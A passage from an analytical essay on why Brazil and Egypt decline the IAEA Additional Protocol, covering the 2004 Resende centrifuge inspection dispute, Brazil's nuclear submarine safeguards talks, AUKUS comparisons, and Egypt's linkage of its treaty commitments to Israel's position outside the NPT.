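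The trust between Brazil and Argentina is much less useful to other governments, because they cannot inspect it and because the two countries share some interests even though others conflict. Duarte describes their nuclear cooperation as a means of getting around barriers the non-proliferation regime had put in their way. Nobody has produced evidence that either country has used ABACC to shield the other, and the records of both ABACC and the IAEA on declared material are clean. But a country that already knows how to build centrifuges would be more likely to run a secret programme at a separate site than to divert uranium from a plant where both agencies' inspectors count it.

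## Brazil's enrichment plant and nuclear submarine

Brazil may also refuse the Additional Protocol because of its centrifuges. The navy designed them, keeps their workings secret and plans to fuel a submarine with the uranium they enrich. A government with such a program might dislike the protocol whether or not the nuclear-weapon states disarmed. The main evidence for this explanation is a 2004 dispute between Brazil and the IAEA, although it was not about the protocol.

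### The dispute over Resende

The navy began developing centrifuges and a small reactor to drive submarines in 1979, as part of the secret programme that Sarney later revealed. In 2000 the state-owned company that fuels Brazil's power reactors hired the navy to equip a commercial-scale enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, the company planned four modules and expected to reach full capacity in 2015. The first module would hold four cascades, which are groups of centrifuges piped together so that each stage enriches the uranium gas a little further.

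Before an enrichment plant starts up, the state and the IAEA have to agree on what inspectors will see and measure. The IAEA wanted a full view of the cascade hall, but Brazil put a screen around the centrifuges. Brazilian officials reportedly turned inspectors away twice in early 2004, and they kept much of the plant out of sight during a visit in April.

Brazil said it was protecting a commercial secret. Its centrifuge used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a significant advantage over competitors. It reportedly worried that two hours' notice of an inspection would not give staff time to cover the sensitive parts. Some critics replied that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had tried a similar design and dropped it as inefficient. The commercial stakes were also small in 2004. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil did not plan to export enriched uranium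 until 2015, and that making its own fuel for its two reactors would save perhaps $10 million to $12 million a year.

In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, an article in *Science*, Milhollin and Palmer (2004) suspected that Brazil was really hiding where its centrifuge design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to try him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was some evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The evidence against his claim was circumstantial, but if the suspicion was right, Brazil was trying to avoid embarrassment as well as protect its own technology.

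The IAEA had a good reason to look behind the screen. Inspectors measure the uranium entering and leaving an enrichment plant. If the operator secretly connected a second supply of uranium to the same centrifuges and removed the product through a separate pipe, the declared quantities would still balance, and the plant would look less efficient than it was. Milhollin and Palmer, who raised this possibility, noted that Brazil could cite a smaller pilot plant, where the IAEA had let the navy cover the centrifuges for years and had still certified that no uranium was being diverted. They answered that some uranium always stays in the pipes, and that in a large plant this uncertain amount is big enough to matter.

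The two sides settled that autumn. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) gives the sequence:

- On 19 October inspectors reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves, but not their other components.
- On 16 November they returned to check what Brazil had told them about the steps remaining before enrichment.
- On 24 November Brazil announced that the plant met the safeguards conditions for starting up.
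- On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, confirmed an agreement in principle. He said it would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial secrets.

Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings in the first module covered but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The plan also called for extra surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. Testing with the gas began in February 2005. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

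This was a sensible compromise, because any hidden supply of uranium would need a pipe, and inspectors can look for one without examining the centrifuges' bearings. The IAEA seems to have got most of what it needed, though its demand for new casings suggests that it did not want the covers used on the first module to become permanent.

The 2004 dispute over Resende took place under the Quadripartite Agreement, which already obliged Brazil to let inspectors verify the plant. Brazil and the IAEA would probably have had much the same argument about the cascade hall under an Additional Protocol, since the protocol mainly adds places to visit and does not settle how much of a centrifuge inspectors may see. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that Brazil guards its centrifuges, but only indirect evidence about why it won't sign. Still, Brazil argued for months over a plant it was obliged to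 open, so it could expect more such arguments if it opened its workshops too.

### How many bombs the plant could have fuelled

Milhollin and Palmer also estimated how much weapons material Resende could make if Brazil broke its promises. They assumed that a bomb needs 16 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93.5 per cent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 3,500 separative work units (SWU), a measure of enrichment effort, so the estimates come from dividing the plant's yearly capacity by roughly that number.

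| Stage of the plant | Assumed capacity, SWU a year | Bombs' worth of uranium a year |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 20,000 | 5 to 6 |
| By 2010 | 100,000 | 26 to 31 |
| By 2014 | 200,000 | 53 to 63 |

Enriching the same uranium to 3.5 per cent, the level Brazil's power reactors use, takes more than 2,000 of the 3,500 SWU. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore done over half the enrichment work. Milhollin and Palmer called this "breakout capability", the ability to make weapons before the rest of the world can react.

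The estimate's arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions all favour a high number. It allows 16 kilograms of uranium per bomb, which at that enrichment contain about 15 kilograms of uranium-235, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity is 25. By the IAEA's measure, the first stage could yield material for three or four bombs a year, not five or six. The estimate also assumes that the whole plant would produce weapons material for a full year. Brazil would first have had to rearrange the cascades or run the uranium through them repeatedly, either while two inspectorates monitored the plant or after expelling them. The plant was also far from complete, with only one cascade commissioned by mid-2005.

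Brazil vigorously denied that Resende could make enough for six bombs a year. Its other replies were mostly about intentions. Campos said the programme was exclusively peaceful and cited Brazil's treaties. Ambassador José Maurício Bustani called it "unacceptable" to compare Brazil with countries that had recently admitted secret nuclear work. Milhollin and Palmer had conceded that there was little evidence Brazil wanted the bomb. They worried more about precedent, because Iran was building its own enrichment plant and could demand any concession the IAEA made to Brazil.

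These estimates are a rather weak argument for the protocol. If Brazil rushed to enrich uranium for a bomb at Resende, it would be using a declared plant that inspectors already visit, and the protocol would do little to slow it. The protocol would help much more against a second, secret plant, whose centrifuges would most likely come from the workshops that supply Resende.

### Reactor fuel at sea

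Resende enriches uranium for power stations, but the navy developed its centrifuges with the aim of fuelling a nuclear submarine. Brazil (2022) gave its reasons for wanting one in a working paper for that year's review conference. It has rights over about 4.5 million square kilometres of sea, which supply about 85 per cent of its oil, and 95 per cent of its foreign trade travels by ship. A nuclear-powered submarine can stay submerged far longer than a diesel one and patrol much more of that area. Brazil's submarine will carry only conventional weapons.

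Apart from the five nuclear-weapon states, only India, which is outside the NPT, operates nuclear-powered submarines. The treaty does not forbid them, but their fuel is hard to safeguard. Inspectors normally check nuclear material at regular intervals, but a submarine spends weeks at sea in a secret location. Even in port, the reactor is closed and the fuel's design is classified, because details such as its enrichment and shape could help an adversary work out how the submarine performs. As a result, the IAEA could be unable to verify the uranium in a submarine's core for years.

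The danger depends on how highly the uranium is enriched. Wolfsthal and Williams (2004), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, expected Resende to make weapon-usable uranium for submarine reactors. Brazil now says the submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235. Nobody could build a practical bomb directly from that, but a secret plant could enrich fuel diverted from a submarine to a weapon-usable level with much less work than if it started from natural uranium.

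The standard comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards while it serves a permitted military purpose, such as submarine propulsion. Brazil's equivalent is Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, under which "special procedures" replace the usual ones while the material is in use in a submarine or a prototype reactor. Brazil and Argentina count naval propulsion as a peaceful use, and Brazil holds that the fuel will stay under safeguards through these special procedures. Before using Article 13, Brazil must confirm that the project breaks none of its existing undertakings and that the material will not go into weapons. It confirmed both in a letter to the IAEA in December 2021.

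The special procedures still have to be written. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report to its Board on Brazil, they must let the agency credibly conclude that the fuel has not gone into weapons, while protecting what Brazil considers classified. Inspectors would probably need to verify the uranium before it goes into the reactor, confirm that nobody has opened the reactor between visits, and verify the uranium again when it comes out. Each step could reveal something about the fuel. The IAEA has proposed technical measures to prevent that but has not described them publicly.

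How much inspectors would see depends largely on when the special procedures start and stop. Under Brazil's 2022 paper, spent fuel would return to ordinary safeguards only when it moves from a cooling pool to dry storage, so the special procedures would continue after the fuel leaves the submarine. The starting point matters even more. Stewart (2022), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gathered from interviews with officials that Brazil intended to ask for special procedures across nearly all of its military fuel cycle, including conversion and enrichment plants. He thought so broad a request would alarm many countries. Brazil promised in its paper, published a few weeks later, that all the navy's nuclear facilities would remain under safeguards. That promise is compatible with Stewart's account because special procedures are themselves a kind of safeguard, so it does not settle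 how much inspectors would see.

The talks have moved slowly. Brazil submitted its proposal in May 2022, and the IAEA replied with its own concept that November. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023) says the agency wrote to Brazil in May 2023 to remind it that it owed early design information on the planned facilities. Brazil supplied preliminary information later that month and an update on the prototype reactor in September 2024, when inspectors also tested a way to check the building without seeing its secrets. In May 2026 Brazil said the procedures were still under development. Once the two sides agree, the director general will send the text to the Board of Governors "for appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the Board may reject it.

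The IAEA has also used France's Additional Protocol to learn about the project. After press reports in March 2024 that France would keep helping with the submarines, the agency asked France for any information it owed under that protocol. France replied that it had cooperated on the conventional parts since 2008 and would continue to declare whatever the protocol required. Brazil has no Additional Protocol under which the agency could make the same request.

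### Money and delay

The submarine, named the *Álvaro Alberto*, is far behind schedule. In August 2025 Brazil signed two more contracts with the French shipbuilder Naval Group, together worth over €526 million. Naval News' *Brazil’s nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* put delivery in 2034 or later. By September 2026 the date had slipped to 2038, thirteen years late. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reported that the navy wanted another $194 million a year.

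Brazil has still spent heavily. According to Army Recognition, the director of the navy's nuclear programme confirmed in March 2026 that the programme had cost close to R$40 billion since 2008, and argued for three submarines so that one could always be at sea. *Projeto nuclear da Marinha lidera gastos militares do Brasil* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that the navy's nuclear project was the country's largest military investment in 2025, at R$1.4 billion, ahead of fighter aircraft. In July 2026 the government blocked R$1.43 billion of naval spending. *Brazil Navy Budget Freeze Threatens Nuclear Sub Program* (Rojas, 2026) describes this as a threat to the submarine and to new frigates.

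Negotiators have less time than the delay suggests, because Article 13 also covers the land-based prototype reactor that the navy is building at Iperó in São Paulo state. The prototype will need fuel well before the submarine does.

### Australia's submarines

Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. Like Brazil, it has no nuclear weapons and is negotiating special arrangements with the IAEA, under Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement, but Australia has an Additional Protocol in force.

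| | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Low-enriched uranium, made in Brazil | Highly enriched uranium from the UK and the US |
| Refuelling | Brazil would make any replacement fuel itself | None; sealed reactors fuelled for life |
| Enrichment plants | Yes | None, and barred by treaty from enriching for the submarines |
| Additional Protocol | None | In force |
| First submarine due | 2038 | Early 2030s, bought from the US |
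| Special arrangement with the IAEA | Under negotiation since 2022 | Under negotiation since 2023 |

Australia will hold more dangerous material than Brazil, since highly enriched uranium is much closer to what a bomb needs, but Brazil is better able to make a bomb's material itself because it can enrich uranium and Australia can't. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (2025) defends the Australian plan largely on the ground that Australia lacks the means to make a bomb. The reactors will arrive as welded units. Removing the fuel would disable the submarine, and making that fuel usable in a bomb would require chemical plants that Australia does not have. The British ambassador added that the IAEA can verify that Australia has no such plants, partly through Australia's Additional Protocol.

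That argument would be harder for Brazil to make. When inspectors cannot watch the fuel itself, their confidence has to depend partly on knowing that the country has no secret place to process it. The IAEA can use the protocol's declarations and visits to look for hidden plants in Australia, but in Brazil it has to rely much more on satellite images, information from other governments and Brazil's goodwill. A submarine programme therefore makes the protocol more valuable, especially in a country that already builds centrifuges.

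Australia's example also shows that a state can accept the protocol and keep naval secrets. The AUKUS partners have bound themselves to withhold classified reactor information even from the IAEA. Inspectors have still carried out complementary access and taken environmental samples at places connected with the programme, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's statement to the Board in June. But accepting the protocol is somewhat easier for Australia than for Brazil, because Australia is buying sealed reactors that other countries designed and has few workshops of its own to protect. Its special arrangement was also still unfinished in June 2026.

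Brazil rejects any link between nuclear propulsion and the Additional Protocol. It maintained in a 2022 paper that the right to use nuclear material for propulsion is "not contingent" on a protocol, and nothing in Article 13 contradicts that. The AUKUS partners say they do not want to impose Australia's arrangement on anyone else.

### What a protocol would open

An Additional Protocol would change little inside the plants that inspectors already visit. It would mainly affect the surrounding buildings and the industry that supplies the plants.

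| Place | Inspectors' access now | What a protocol would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade halls at Resende | Regular inspection, with some components covered | Little |
| Other buildings on the Resende and Iperó sites | Only where the safeguards agreement gives a reason to enter | A declaration of every building, and visits at short notice |
| Workshops that make rotor tubes or assemble centrifuges | No routine access | Yearly declarations of location and output, and visits to resolve questions |
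| Laboratories researching enrichment or naval reactors without nuclear material | No routine access | Declarations of state-backed research, and visits to resolve questions |
| The submarine at sea | None | None |

The workshops are the most sensitive of these places. Brazil would have to declare the place where workers fit bearings into centrifuges, but not a factory that makes only the bearings, the part it covered at Resende.

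Managed access should be able to protect the bearings there too. Brazil and the IAEA already used a similar arrangement at Resende, where inspectors saw the pipes and valves while the bearings stayed covered. Inspectors can also count the machines in a workshop without seeing inside them. Fixed covers would also address the old complaint about two hours' notice. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium with centrifuges and have Additional Protocols in force, and their companies have commercial secrets at least as valuable as Brazil's.

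Even managed access would not protect everything. Inspectors would learn how many centrifuges the navy can build in a year, which the navy may well regard as a military secret, and might come across the names of its foreign suppliers. They would also take swipe samples, which could pick up particles left over from the secret programme of the 1980s. A former head of Brazil's atomic energy agency claimed in 2005 that the military had once obtained enriched uranium from an undisclosed source, which the government vehemently denied. There is no evidence that fear of such discoveries shapes Brazil's policy, but Brazil could have that fear even if it has done nothing unlawful since joining the NPT.

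Squassoni and Fite report that Brazilian officials said in 2004 any Brazilian protocol would contain managed access and a national security exclusion like the one in the US protocol. Brazil could get managed access but not the exclusion. If the navy believed that only an exclusion would protect the submarine, no protocol available to Brazil would have satisfied it.

### Whether secrecy explains the refusal

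Secrecy appears to affect whether states accept the protocol. Seven states pressed together for faster disarmament in 2000 as the New Agenda Coalition. The five that later brought protocols into force do not enrich uranium today or build naval reactors, while Brazil does both. Egypt also refuses, although it has no enrichment plant or nuclear submarine programme to hide, so a state can reject the protocol without having technological secrets.

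The order of events supports the same conclusion. Brazil was resisting inspectors at Resende and asking for an exclusion four years before it adopted the disarmament condition. The condition appeared alongside plans for the submarine in a strategy from the Ministry of Defense, which includes the navy. When Brazil defended its lack of a protocol in the 2022 paper on naval propulsion, it cited the protocol's voluntary status and existing inspections, and did not mention disarmament.

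Brazil's argument about disarmament seems to be more than a pretext for secrecy. Brazil was complaining about the nuclear-weapon states' privileges in the 1960s, years before its navy began developing the centrifuges it now guards. Squassoni and Fite also write that Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 on the assumption that it would take on no safeguards duties beyond those it had already accepted. That assumption concerns the terms of joining, and a country with no secrets could hold it too. Brazil has also been willing to bargain over secrecy, at Resende in 2004 and over the submarine since 2022. If secrecy were its only objection to the protocol, it would probably have proposed a version with strict managed access at some point in the past twenty years, and there is no public sign that it has.

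The diplomats' objection to unequal duties and the navy's wish for secrecy probably coexist, and each makes the other more durable. Diplomats can refuse the protocol on a principle that many other countries share, without discussing centrifuge bearings, and the navy avoids inspectors' visits it does not want. Neither group has to accept the other's reason. Better managed-access arrangements might reassure the navy but would not resolve the diplomats' complaint, and deep cuts in the nuclear-weapon states' arsenals would not make the navy's workshops any less secret.

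## Egypt's refusal while Israel stays outside the treaty

Egypt's first objection to the Additional Protocol is that other governments keep asking it to accept more while Israel, which never joined the NPT, is not bound by the duties Egypt accepted decades ago. Egypt has no centrifuge workshops or naval reactors to shield. Like Brazil, it accuses the nuclear-weapon states of breaking their promise to disarm, but it can't accuse Israel of this because Israel made no such promise under the treaty.

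Although Israel is outside the treaty, IAEA inspectors visit a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq under an older agreement that covers only that site. They have no access to the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, where most outside experts believe Israel made the plutonium for a nuclear arsenal. Israel neither confirms nor denies having one.

### From the 1974 proposal to ratification

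Egypt signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, but did not ratify it for more than twelve years. In 1974, before ratifying, Egypt joined Iran in proposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, in which all states would give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that December. The NPT could work reasonably well without Israel, but the zone required Israel's participation. Israel has usually answered that the region's states should make peace first and then negotiate a zone directly with one another.

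Egypt ratified the NPT on 22 February 1981, two years after its peace treaty with Israel, without waiting for Israel to join. The Foreign Ministry explained why in a statement attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (1981). The ministry expected industrialised countries to help Egypt build nuclear power stations, and it expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the two superpowers over disarmament. It also said that joining served Egypt's vital interests "insofar as" the treaty curbed the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly in the Middle East. The phrase had no legal effect, but it shows what Egypt hoped to get from the treaty. In the covering letter, Egypt's ambassador called ratification a "tangible contribution" to a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons.

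Egypt's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 30 June 1982, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Egypt and the Agency*. By then Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq, and the Security Council had called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, but Israel did not do so. Egyptian diplomats who now refuse to act before Israel does can point out that Israel did not follow when Egypt joined the treaty in 1981.

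### What the 1995 resolution bought

In 1995, 25 years after the NPT took effect, its parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Several Arab governments were reluctant to make permanent a treaty that Israel had not joined. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) records that on 11 May the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, noted that a majority existed for indefinite extension and proposed adopting it without a vote. Nobody objected. At the same meeting, the conference waived its 24-hour rule and adopted, also without a vote, a resolution on the Middle East that Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted the day before.

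The *Resolution on the Middle East*, adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, calls on all states in the region "without exception" to join the treaty and accept full safeguards. It also calls for practical steps towards a verifiable zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and asks the nuclear-weapon states in particular to exert "their utmost efforts" to bring the zone about. The resolution sets no date and does not name Israel, an omission Jordan's delegate regretted. Syria's delegate said the resolution would be "devoid of any meaning" unless Israel joined the NPT.

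Egypt describes the resolution as part of the deal for extending the treaty. It is right, although the deal was specifically for extending it without a vote. A simple majority of the parties could extend the treaty, and 111 of them, well over half, had sponsored the proposal to do so indefinitely. But a vote would have put on record how many governments disliked making the treaty permanent, and the resolution helped the sponsors avoid one. Malaysia's delegate told the meeting that there was no consensus for indefinite extension and that he would have preferred a secret ballot. All the parties later accepted Egypt's account, when the 2010 review conference called the resolution an integral part of the package on which they had extended the treaty without a vote.

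The two halves of that exchange were very unequal in timing. The extension took effect at once and had no end date, whereas the zone depended on efforts that other governments would make later. In its own history of the proposal, Egypt recounts what followed:

- In 2000 the review conference named Israel as the only state in the region outside the NPT and called for it to join.
- In 2010 the parties agreed that the UN secretary-general and the resolution's three sponsors would convene a conference on the zone in 2012. The conveners took almost 17 months to appoint a facilitator, and then postponed the conference indefinitely.
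- In 2018 the Arab states turned to the General Assembly, which asked the secretary-general to hold a conference on the zone every year until the region's states agree on a treaty.

Egypt called the postponement a breach of the conveners' obligations, since every state in the region but one had committed to attend. The NPT Review Conference (2010) had already recorded regret that "little progress" had followed the 1995 resolution. The annual conference had met six times by April 2026. Israel has stayed away, and so has the United States, which could attend as an observer. Israel may well be staying away because it expects a conference with the 1995 resolution as its terms of reference to concentrate on Israeli weapons. Fear of being outvoted would not easily explain its absence, because the conference decides everything by consensus and Israel could block any text it disliked if it came.

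Egypt still wins the votes it asks for, but none of them has brought inspectors to Dimona. In September 2025, 120 countries supported its yearly IAEA resolution on safeguards in the Middle East, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025). For thirty years Egypt has been able to cite a promise about Israel that the NPT's parties keep repeating but have not carried out, so its complaint rests on more than a general sense of unfairness.

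### The refusal of December 2007

Egypt had been able to sign the protocol for a decade when it made its best-known refusal on 11 December 2007. Ramzy Ezzeldin Ramzy, the deputy foreign minister, announced it to the Egyptian Council on Foreign Affairs in a speech he delivered for his minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit. According to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*, Ramzy said that Israel "chooses to stay outside international legitimacy" and that in comparison Egypt would accept no additional commitment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Nuclear Chronology* (2011) cites a news report of the refusal from the following day.

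Ramzy also said that Egypt would not sign because the protocol was voluntary. According to a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, the text of the speech that the ministry handed out included an objection to governments that wanted to make the protocol a precondition for supplying nuclear technology. Egypt had announced in late October that it would build several nuclear power stations, so such a precondition could affect its plans. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt won't sign UN nuclear watchdog protocols* describes Ramzy as reiterating the refusal, so Egypt had stated it before.

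Two of these reasons would still apply if Israel joined the NPT. The protocol would remain voluntary, and Egypt could still object to suppliers who demanded it. In the published accounts, Ramzy compares Egypt's duties with Israel's but never says that Egypt would sign the protocol if Israel joined the treaty.

A private remark by Aboul Gheit earlier that year points to another possible motive. On 3 February 2007 he met Robert Joseph, a senior US arms control official, soon after members of Egypt's parliament had called for a nuclear weapons programme. According to a secret cable that later leaked (US Embassy Cairo, 2007), he told Joseph that Egypt would "absolutely" remain peaceful "unless I am threatened by more than one player in the region", and that if everyone else was going to be "macho", Egypt would have to be as well. He added that Egypt neither intended nor wanted this.

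Aboul Gheit's remark suggests that Egypt values its freedom to reconsider going without a bomb, but it is weak evidence that Egypt plans to use that freedom. He was talking mainly about Iran, and he was asking the United States to help keep the region calm, so he had a reason to exaggerate what would happen otherwise. Egypt has since had almost twenty years to build an enrichment plant and has not done so. Still, a government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb would have good reason to avoid the protocol, which would make secret preparations harder.

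### The statement of 4 May 2026

Egypt gave its fullest recent account of its position at the 2026 review conference, the day before Brazil gave its own. Its delegation prepared the Arabic text, *بيان وفد جمهورية مصر العربية* ("Statement of the delegation of the Arab Republic of Egypt"), for the committee that deals with safeguards and regional zones (Permanent Mission of Egypt to the United Nations, 2026).

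Egypt starts from the fact that Somalia, Guinea and Equatorial Guinea had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements, so every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT had now done what Article III requires. It concludes that the urgent task is to bring in the states still outside the treaty, as non-nuclear-weapon states under full safeguards. It asks the conference to demand that they join immediately and without conditions, and it puts Israel first among them. Egypt wants safeguards extended to more countries before they are strengthened in the countries already covered. Supporters of the Additional Protocol draw the opposite conclusion from the same milestone, arguing that with the basic agreements complete, the IAEA should now get the stronger protocol everywhere.

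The delegation holds that a comprehensive safeguards agreement is the only binding legal requirement for verification, and that trying to make the Additional Protocol compulsory would violate the treaty's text and upset its balance of rights and duties. It argues that such attempts would further burden states that keep their commitments, while non-parties have no similar duties. In its view, signing the protocol is a sovereign decision that nobody may impose or turn into a condition.

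Egypt's legal argument is sound, for the same reasons that apply to Brazil, and its comparison with non-parties is accurate for Israel. But no government at the conference could have imposed the protocol on Egypt, because the parties decide by consensus and a protocol needs Egypt's own signature. Egypt's objection is more relevant to exporters, who can refuse to sell reactors, and to the IAEA's evolving methods, which the delegation warned should not use sources of information or standards of evaluation that go beyond what the law provides.

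In a later passage, Egypt says it sees attempts to quietly legitimize proliferation under labels such as "proliferation to friendly states", and to entrench a deceptive division between "responsible" and "irresponsible" nuclear states. It categorically rejects both ideas and warns that they could lead other countries to reconsider their own commitments. The passage names no country, but it is plainly relevant to Israel. If governments accept nuclear weapons in states they consider responsible, a state with powerful friends can keep its arsenal outside the treaty indefinitely, and its neighbours have no rule to appeal to.

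The NPT also divides states into two classes, but it does so by a date, 1 January 1967, rather than by behaviour, and pairs the division with a duty to disarm. Egypt can therefore accept the treaty's division as temporary and still object to one based on reputation, which would have no natural end and would be drawn by the most influential countries. In the general debate on 28 April, the Permanent Mission of Egypt to the United Nations (2026) had argued that a division based on reputation would open the way to justifying nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

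Egypt's own position also includes judgements about behaviour, however. In the part of its May statement on nuclear testing, the delegation asks the conference to distinguish non-nuclear-weapon states that have kept their obligations from nuclear-armed states and non-parties. It also maintains that decades of IAEA reports confirm that non-nuclear-weapon states have met their obligations. Most have, but Iraq and Syria did not, and in one report the IAEA found that Egypt had not fully met its own.

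The two 2026 statements also show that Egypt and Brazil are not a bloc. Egypt wants verification of naval reactor fuel to continue "without interruption", a standard that Brazil could have difficulty meeting with its submarine. Egypt would like more checking of the nuclear-weapon states, and in April it proposed a permanent mechanism for them to report on disarmament against common, measurable criteria.

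### Whether Egypt's duties should depend on Israel's

Egypt's argument depends on comparing inspection duties across a region, not only among the NPT's members. The protocol would add to Egypt's duties and leave Israel's unchanged, and Egypt concludes that a state may fairly decline a voluntary duty that widens such a gap. It also seems to assume that signing would give up leverage for bringing Israel into the treaty.

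The regional comparison is flawed because Israel's arsenal has no bearing on what is inside Egypt. Jordan, Libya, Saudi Arabia and Israel all have an interest in knowing whether Egypt has undeclared nuclear material, and they could not learn that from a visit to Dimona. The protocol also would not obviously put Egypt in greater danger from Israel, because inspectors would mostly look at civilian research and industry.

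Resentment of Israel's position outside the treaty is evidently not enough to make an Arab government refuse an Additional Protocol. Jordan's delegate told the 1995 conference that Israel's uninspected nuclear installations threatened Jordan's security and the people who lived near them. Jordan is also much closer to Dimona than Cairo is, yet it brought an Additional Protocol into force in 1998. Iraq, Kuwait, Libya and the United Arab Emirates have since done the same.

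In a letter that the IAEA (2003) circulated, Egypt complained that other governments were devoting people and money to recent proliferation cases while Israel received "little more than lukewarm verbal calls" to join the NPT. On this view, each new tool for inspecting NPT members makes the system look stronger but does nothing about the region's only nuclear arsenal. Egypt Today's *Egypt advocates for NPT to include all Middle East countries ‘without exception’* (2025) reports that the Foreign Ministry made a similar complaint more recently, arguing that universal membership would prevent double standards.

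The stronger reply is Egypt's complaint, in its history of the zone, that Israel refuses to join the treaty "while enjoying its practical benefits". Israel's neighbours have all promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects them without restricting Israel's own freedom. If Egypt signed the protocol, Israel would learn still more about Egypt without having to give anything in return. Economists call this free riding, and withholding part of the benefit is a normal response to it.

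Egypt's refusal gives it leverage only if Israel wants more inspections in Egypt enough to make a concession for them. Israel has not changed its position in the 29 years since the IAEA approved the model protocol. It regards nuclear ambiguity as protection against threats to its existence, and it has its own intelligence on Egypt, so a few more inspections near Cairo are worth very little to it compared with what Egypt is asking it to give up.

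Egyptian diplomats can answer that cooperation hasn't brought Israel into the treaty either. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981. According to the 2003 letter, six more Arab states joined after 1991, which completed Arab membership, and in 1995 the Arab states let the treaty become permanent. Israel remained outside throughout. This is a fair argument against the claim that Egypt's signing the Additional Protocol would encourage Israel to join the treaty, but it doesn't show that refusing to sign helps.

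Egypt's refusal may be aimed mainly at the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution, especially the United States, and pressure on them has produced some results. Egypt and its allies obtained the resolution in 1995 and, in 2010, a plan for a regional conference. They had leverage both times because the other parties wanted agreement without a vote. Egypt has that leverage at every review conference whether or not it signs the protocol, so these successes are not good evidence that withholding its signature helps.

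Egypt's condition is clearer than Brazil's. Anyone could tell whether Israel had joined the NPT and opened its facilities, whereas Brazil has never said how much disarmament would be enough. But only Israel can meet Egypt's condition. The nuclear-weapon states could at least start to meet Brazil's demand themselves, while the European governments that ask Egypt to sign cannot offer concessions on Israel's behalf. Egypt's argument is reasonable as a statement about fairness, and the free-riding point is strong, but the argument is much less convincing as a plan for changing Israel's policy.

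### Other treaties Egypt has not completed

Egypt handles several other arms control treaties in the same way. The statuses in the middle column come from *Egypt*, a profile by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks support for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | Egypt | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, not ratified | Never signed |
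| Chemical Weapons Convention | Never joined | Signed 1993, not ratified |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| African nuclear-weapon-free zone | Signed 1996, not ratified | Outside the zone |
| Treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons | Voted for the text in 2017, not a party | Stayed away from the talks, not a party |

Egypt has made the link to Israel most explicit over the test ban. JURIST's *Egypt refuses to ratify nuclear treaty* (2005) reports that Aboul Gheit, answering a call for ratification that August, said Egypt would not ratify until Israel joined the NPT. He was using the test ban to press Israel to join the NPT, not to seek equal treatment under the test ban, since Israel had gone exactly as far on it as Egypt had. Egypt's refusal affects other countries considerably, because the test ban can't enter into force until 44 named states, including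 Egypt, have ratified it. In May 2026 Egypt's delegation nevertheless mainly blamed nuclear-armed states and non-parties for the delay.

Egypt has also long tied joining the Chemical Weapons Convention to Israel's nuclear status, but its motive there is harder to determine. That convention allows intrusive inspections, and most historians accept that Egyptian forces used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, so the government may have had something to hide. Secrecy is a poor explanation for why Egypt hasn't joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

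Egypt's failure to ratify the treaty creating an African nuclear-weapon-free zone is the oddest case. In its 1981 statement Egypt claimed credit for working towards such a zone, and African governments signed the treaty in Cairo. Egypt is already bound by the treaty's central promise under the NPT, so ratifying would require little more of it. Not ratifying puts no visible pressure on Israel and mostly keeps Egypt's policy uniform.

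This record makes it more likely that Egypt means what it says about Israel. If Egypt had invented the comparison only to keep inspectors out of its laboratories, it would not have needed to apply it to treaties without inspectors. The record also shows that Egypt's habit of refusing has spread well beyond cases where refusal could plausibly win a concession.

### The experiments Egypt did not declare

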